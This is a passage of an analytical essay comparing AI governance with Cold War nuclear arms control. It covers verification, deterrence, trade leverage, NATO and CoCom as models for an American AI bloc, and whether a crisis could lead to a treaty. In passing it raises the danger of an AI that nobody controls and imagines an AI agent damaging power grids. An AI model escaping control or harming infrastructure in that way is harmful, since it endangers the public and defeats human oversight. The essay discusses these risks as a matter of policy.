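AI negotiators would also find it harder to decide what to count. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even an old bomb changes its position in the world. AI's value rises by degrees, so there is no comparable threshold for a country to cross. A model can also spread much more easily than a bomb. In August 1945 the American government published a report on how its scientists had built the bomb, and the Soviet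 secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian. The Soviet Union still needed four years to find uranium, build reactors and test a weapon. A government that stole a model's weights could run it as soon as it had enough chips. Counting chips is therefore the nearest equivalent to guarding uranium, but it can't reverse the theft of a model's weights.

Hiroshima persuaded many Americans that atomic energy needed international control, but it also persuaded Stalin to speed up his bomb programme. AI has not caused a comparable disaster, and many supporters of a treaty think a visible one would persuade governments to act. A disaster that showed both the danger and the power of AI might have the same mixed effect as Hiroshima, particularly if a government thought its own engineers would have prevented it.

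The American nuclear monopoly brought less power than many had expected, which is a reason to question the assumption, made by supporters of racing, that a lead in AI would bring great power. Secretary of State James Byrnes turned to international control partly because the bomb was not helping him to win concessions from Moscow. Several American generals did favour a preventive attack during the monopoly, and the military analyst George Eliot wanted Washington to threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Harry Truman did not attack, partly because Americans were tired of war. The United States also had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947. A leader in AI might gain usable power much faster if AI speeds up its own development, but may otherwise gain as little as Byrnes did from the bomb.

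Nuclear rivals could accept limits because, once each was sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, more warheads added little to its safety. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point in AI beyond which further advances add little. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues' volume, suggests that existing nuclear weapons may create one. He argues that even a very advanced AI could not reliably find and destroy every missile of a well-prepared rival, because the attacker could not test the plan and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems. If he is right, China could still deter an invasion even if it lost the AI race.

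Fearon's argument should make a government less desperate to win if its leaders believe it, but it does not reduce the danger from an AI that nobody controls. In the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that fear of a disarming attack could lead a state to strike even if such an attack were technically impossible.

The United States and China trade far more than the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. This trade gives Washington and Beijing ways to punish cheating without going to war, which should make agreements easier to enforce. But both have also restricted exports of chips or critical minerals in disputes that had nothing to do with cheating. A country that expects its rival to cut off supplies anyway has less to lose by breaking an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other and have less opposed interests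 than those of 1946. The chip controls imposed since then make the claim about interests less convincing.

### Alliances then and now

Supporters of an AI bloc can look to two Western institutions, NATO and CoCom. NATO, founded in 1949, extended American nuclear protection to Western Europe. CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, started work around the same time and kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc.

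| | NATO's nuclear guarantee | CoCom | American AI bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| What allies get | Protection from attack | A technologically weaker enemy | Chips, models and investment |
| Who decides | The American president | Members, by unanimous agreement | Washington through licences, companies through contracts |
| How it fails | The United States does not act in a war | A member's company sells anyway | Access shrinks or stops |
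| What the United States needs from allies | Bases and troops | Matching export controls | Memory, chip factories and chipmaking machines |

One American arsenal could protect every ally at once. Under NATO's nuclear sharing, the United States keeps bombs at bases in several European countries, whose aircraft would deliver some of them in a war. American personnel guard the bombs, and only the president can release them. Allies still worried that the United States would not risk its own cities for theirs, which is one reason Charles de Gaulle wanted a French bomb. But the American promise of protection helped persuade West Germany not to build nuclear weapons.

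Unlike the nuclear guarantee, access to AI is a promise Washington can reduce a little at a time, for one country or one model, and chips that serve an ally's customers can't serve American ones at the same moment. Allies noticed this in 2026, when Washington temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable. But allies use AI every day, so they can see whether the United States is keeping its word, whereas nobody has ever had to test the nuclear guarantee. An American promise to defend allies' networks with the best American models would be closer to NATO's, because it would commit Washington to protect allies without handing the models over.

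European governments do not seem ready to rely on such a promise. Seven of them have started a joint AI laboratory, partly to depend less on American companies. West Germany could do without nuclear weapons because it hoped never to need them, but every modern economy needs AI.

CoCom is the closer model for chip controls. Its members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and any member could block another's request for an exception. The system was informal, and companies sometimes evaded it. In the early 1980s, companies in Japan and Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. But CoCom lasted until 1994, because its members relied on American protection and sold little to the Soviet bloc.

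Today's allies also rely on American protection, but China is one of their largest customers, and they have bargaining power because they supply technology the United States can't easily replace. Most of the uranium for the first American bombs came from the Belgian Congo, but within about 15 years the United States was mining plenty of its own. It can't replace ASML's machines or TSMC's factories as quickly. The United States therefore needs its allies' consent more than it did under CoCom, yet members of Pax Silica have not agreed to a common list of controlled exports.

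The Cold War also shows that pressing countries to choose between rival powers can backfire. In 1956 Washington withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, partly because Egypt was buying arms from the Soviet bloc. Egypt then seized the Suez Canal, and Moscow later financed the dam. Countries such as Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia, which use American chips and Chinese models, could respond to an American ultimatum by moving closer to Beijing. Washington has more to offer them than it had for Egypt, at least while China can't match American chips.

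### Whether a crisis could change minds

Supporters of an AI treaty reply that nuclear agreements also looked impossible at first. Talks on banning nuclear tests began in 1958 but produced no treaty for years. Ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests. Zaidi and Dafoe find that governments take radical proposals seriously when a new technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics seems to be in crisis. A bad enough scare might lead Trump to drop his opposition to global rules.

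Some crises made the arms race worse. The first Soviet atomic test in 1949 led the United States to develop the hydrogen bomb, and the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 led it to build missiles faster. These events frightened one side and encouraged the other, whereas the Cuban missile crisis frightened both leaders at once, and each could see that the other wanted a way out. An AI agent that damaged American and Chinese power grids in the same week might have an effect similar to the Cuban crisis, but a sudden Chinese breakthrough would be more like Sputnik.

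Governments may also have little time to reach an agreement after a crisis. American officials went from serious interest in international control of atomic energy to using the negotiations for propaganda in less than a year. Governments that wanted an AI crisis to lead to an agreement would need a draft treaty and tested verification methods before it happened.

Even the Cuban missile crisis led only to modest agreements at first, and limits on missiles took another nine years. Missile technology changed slowly enough for diplomats to keep up, but AI may not. If algorithms keep improving at the recent rate, a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train would need only about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP after nine years, which is below the level at which training would require approval under MIRI's draft agreement.
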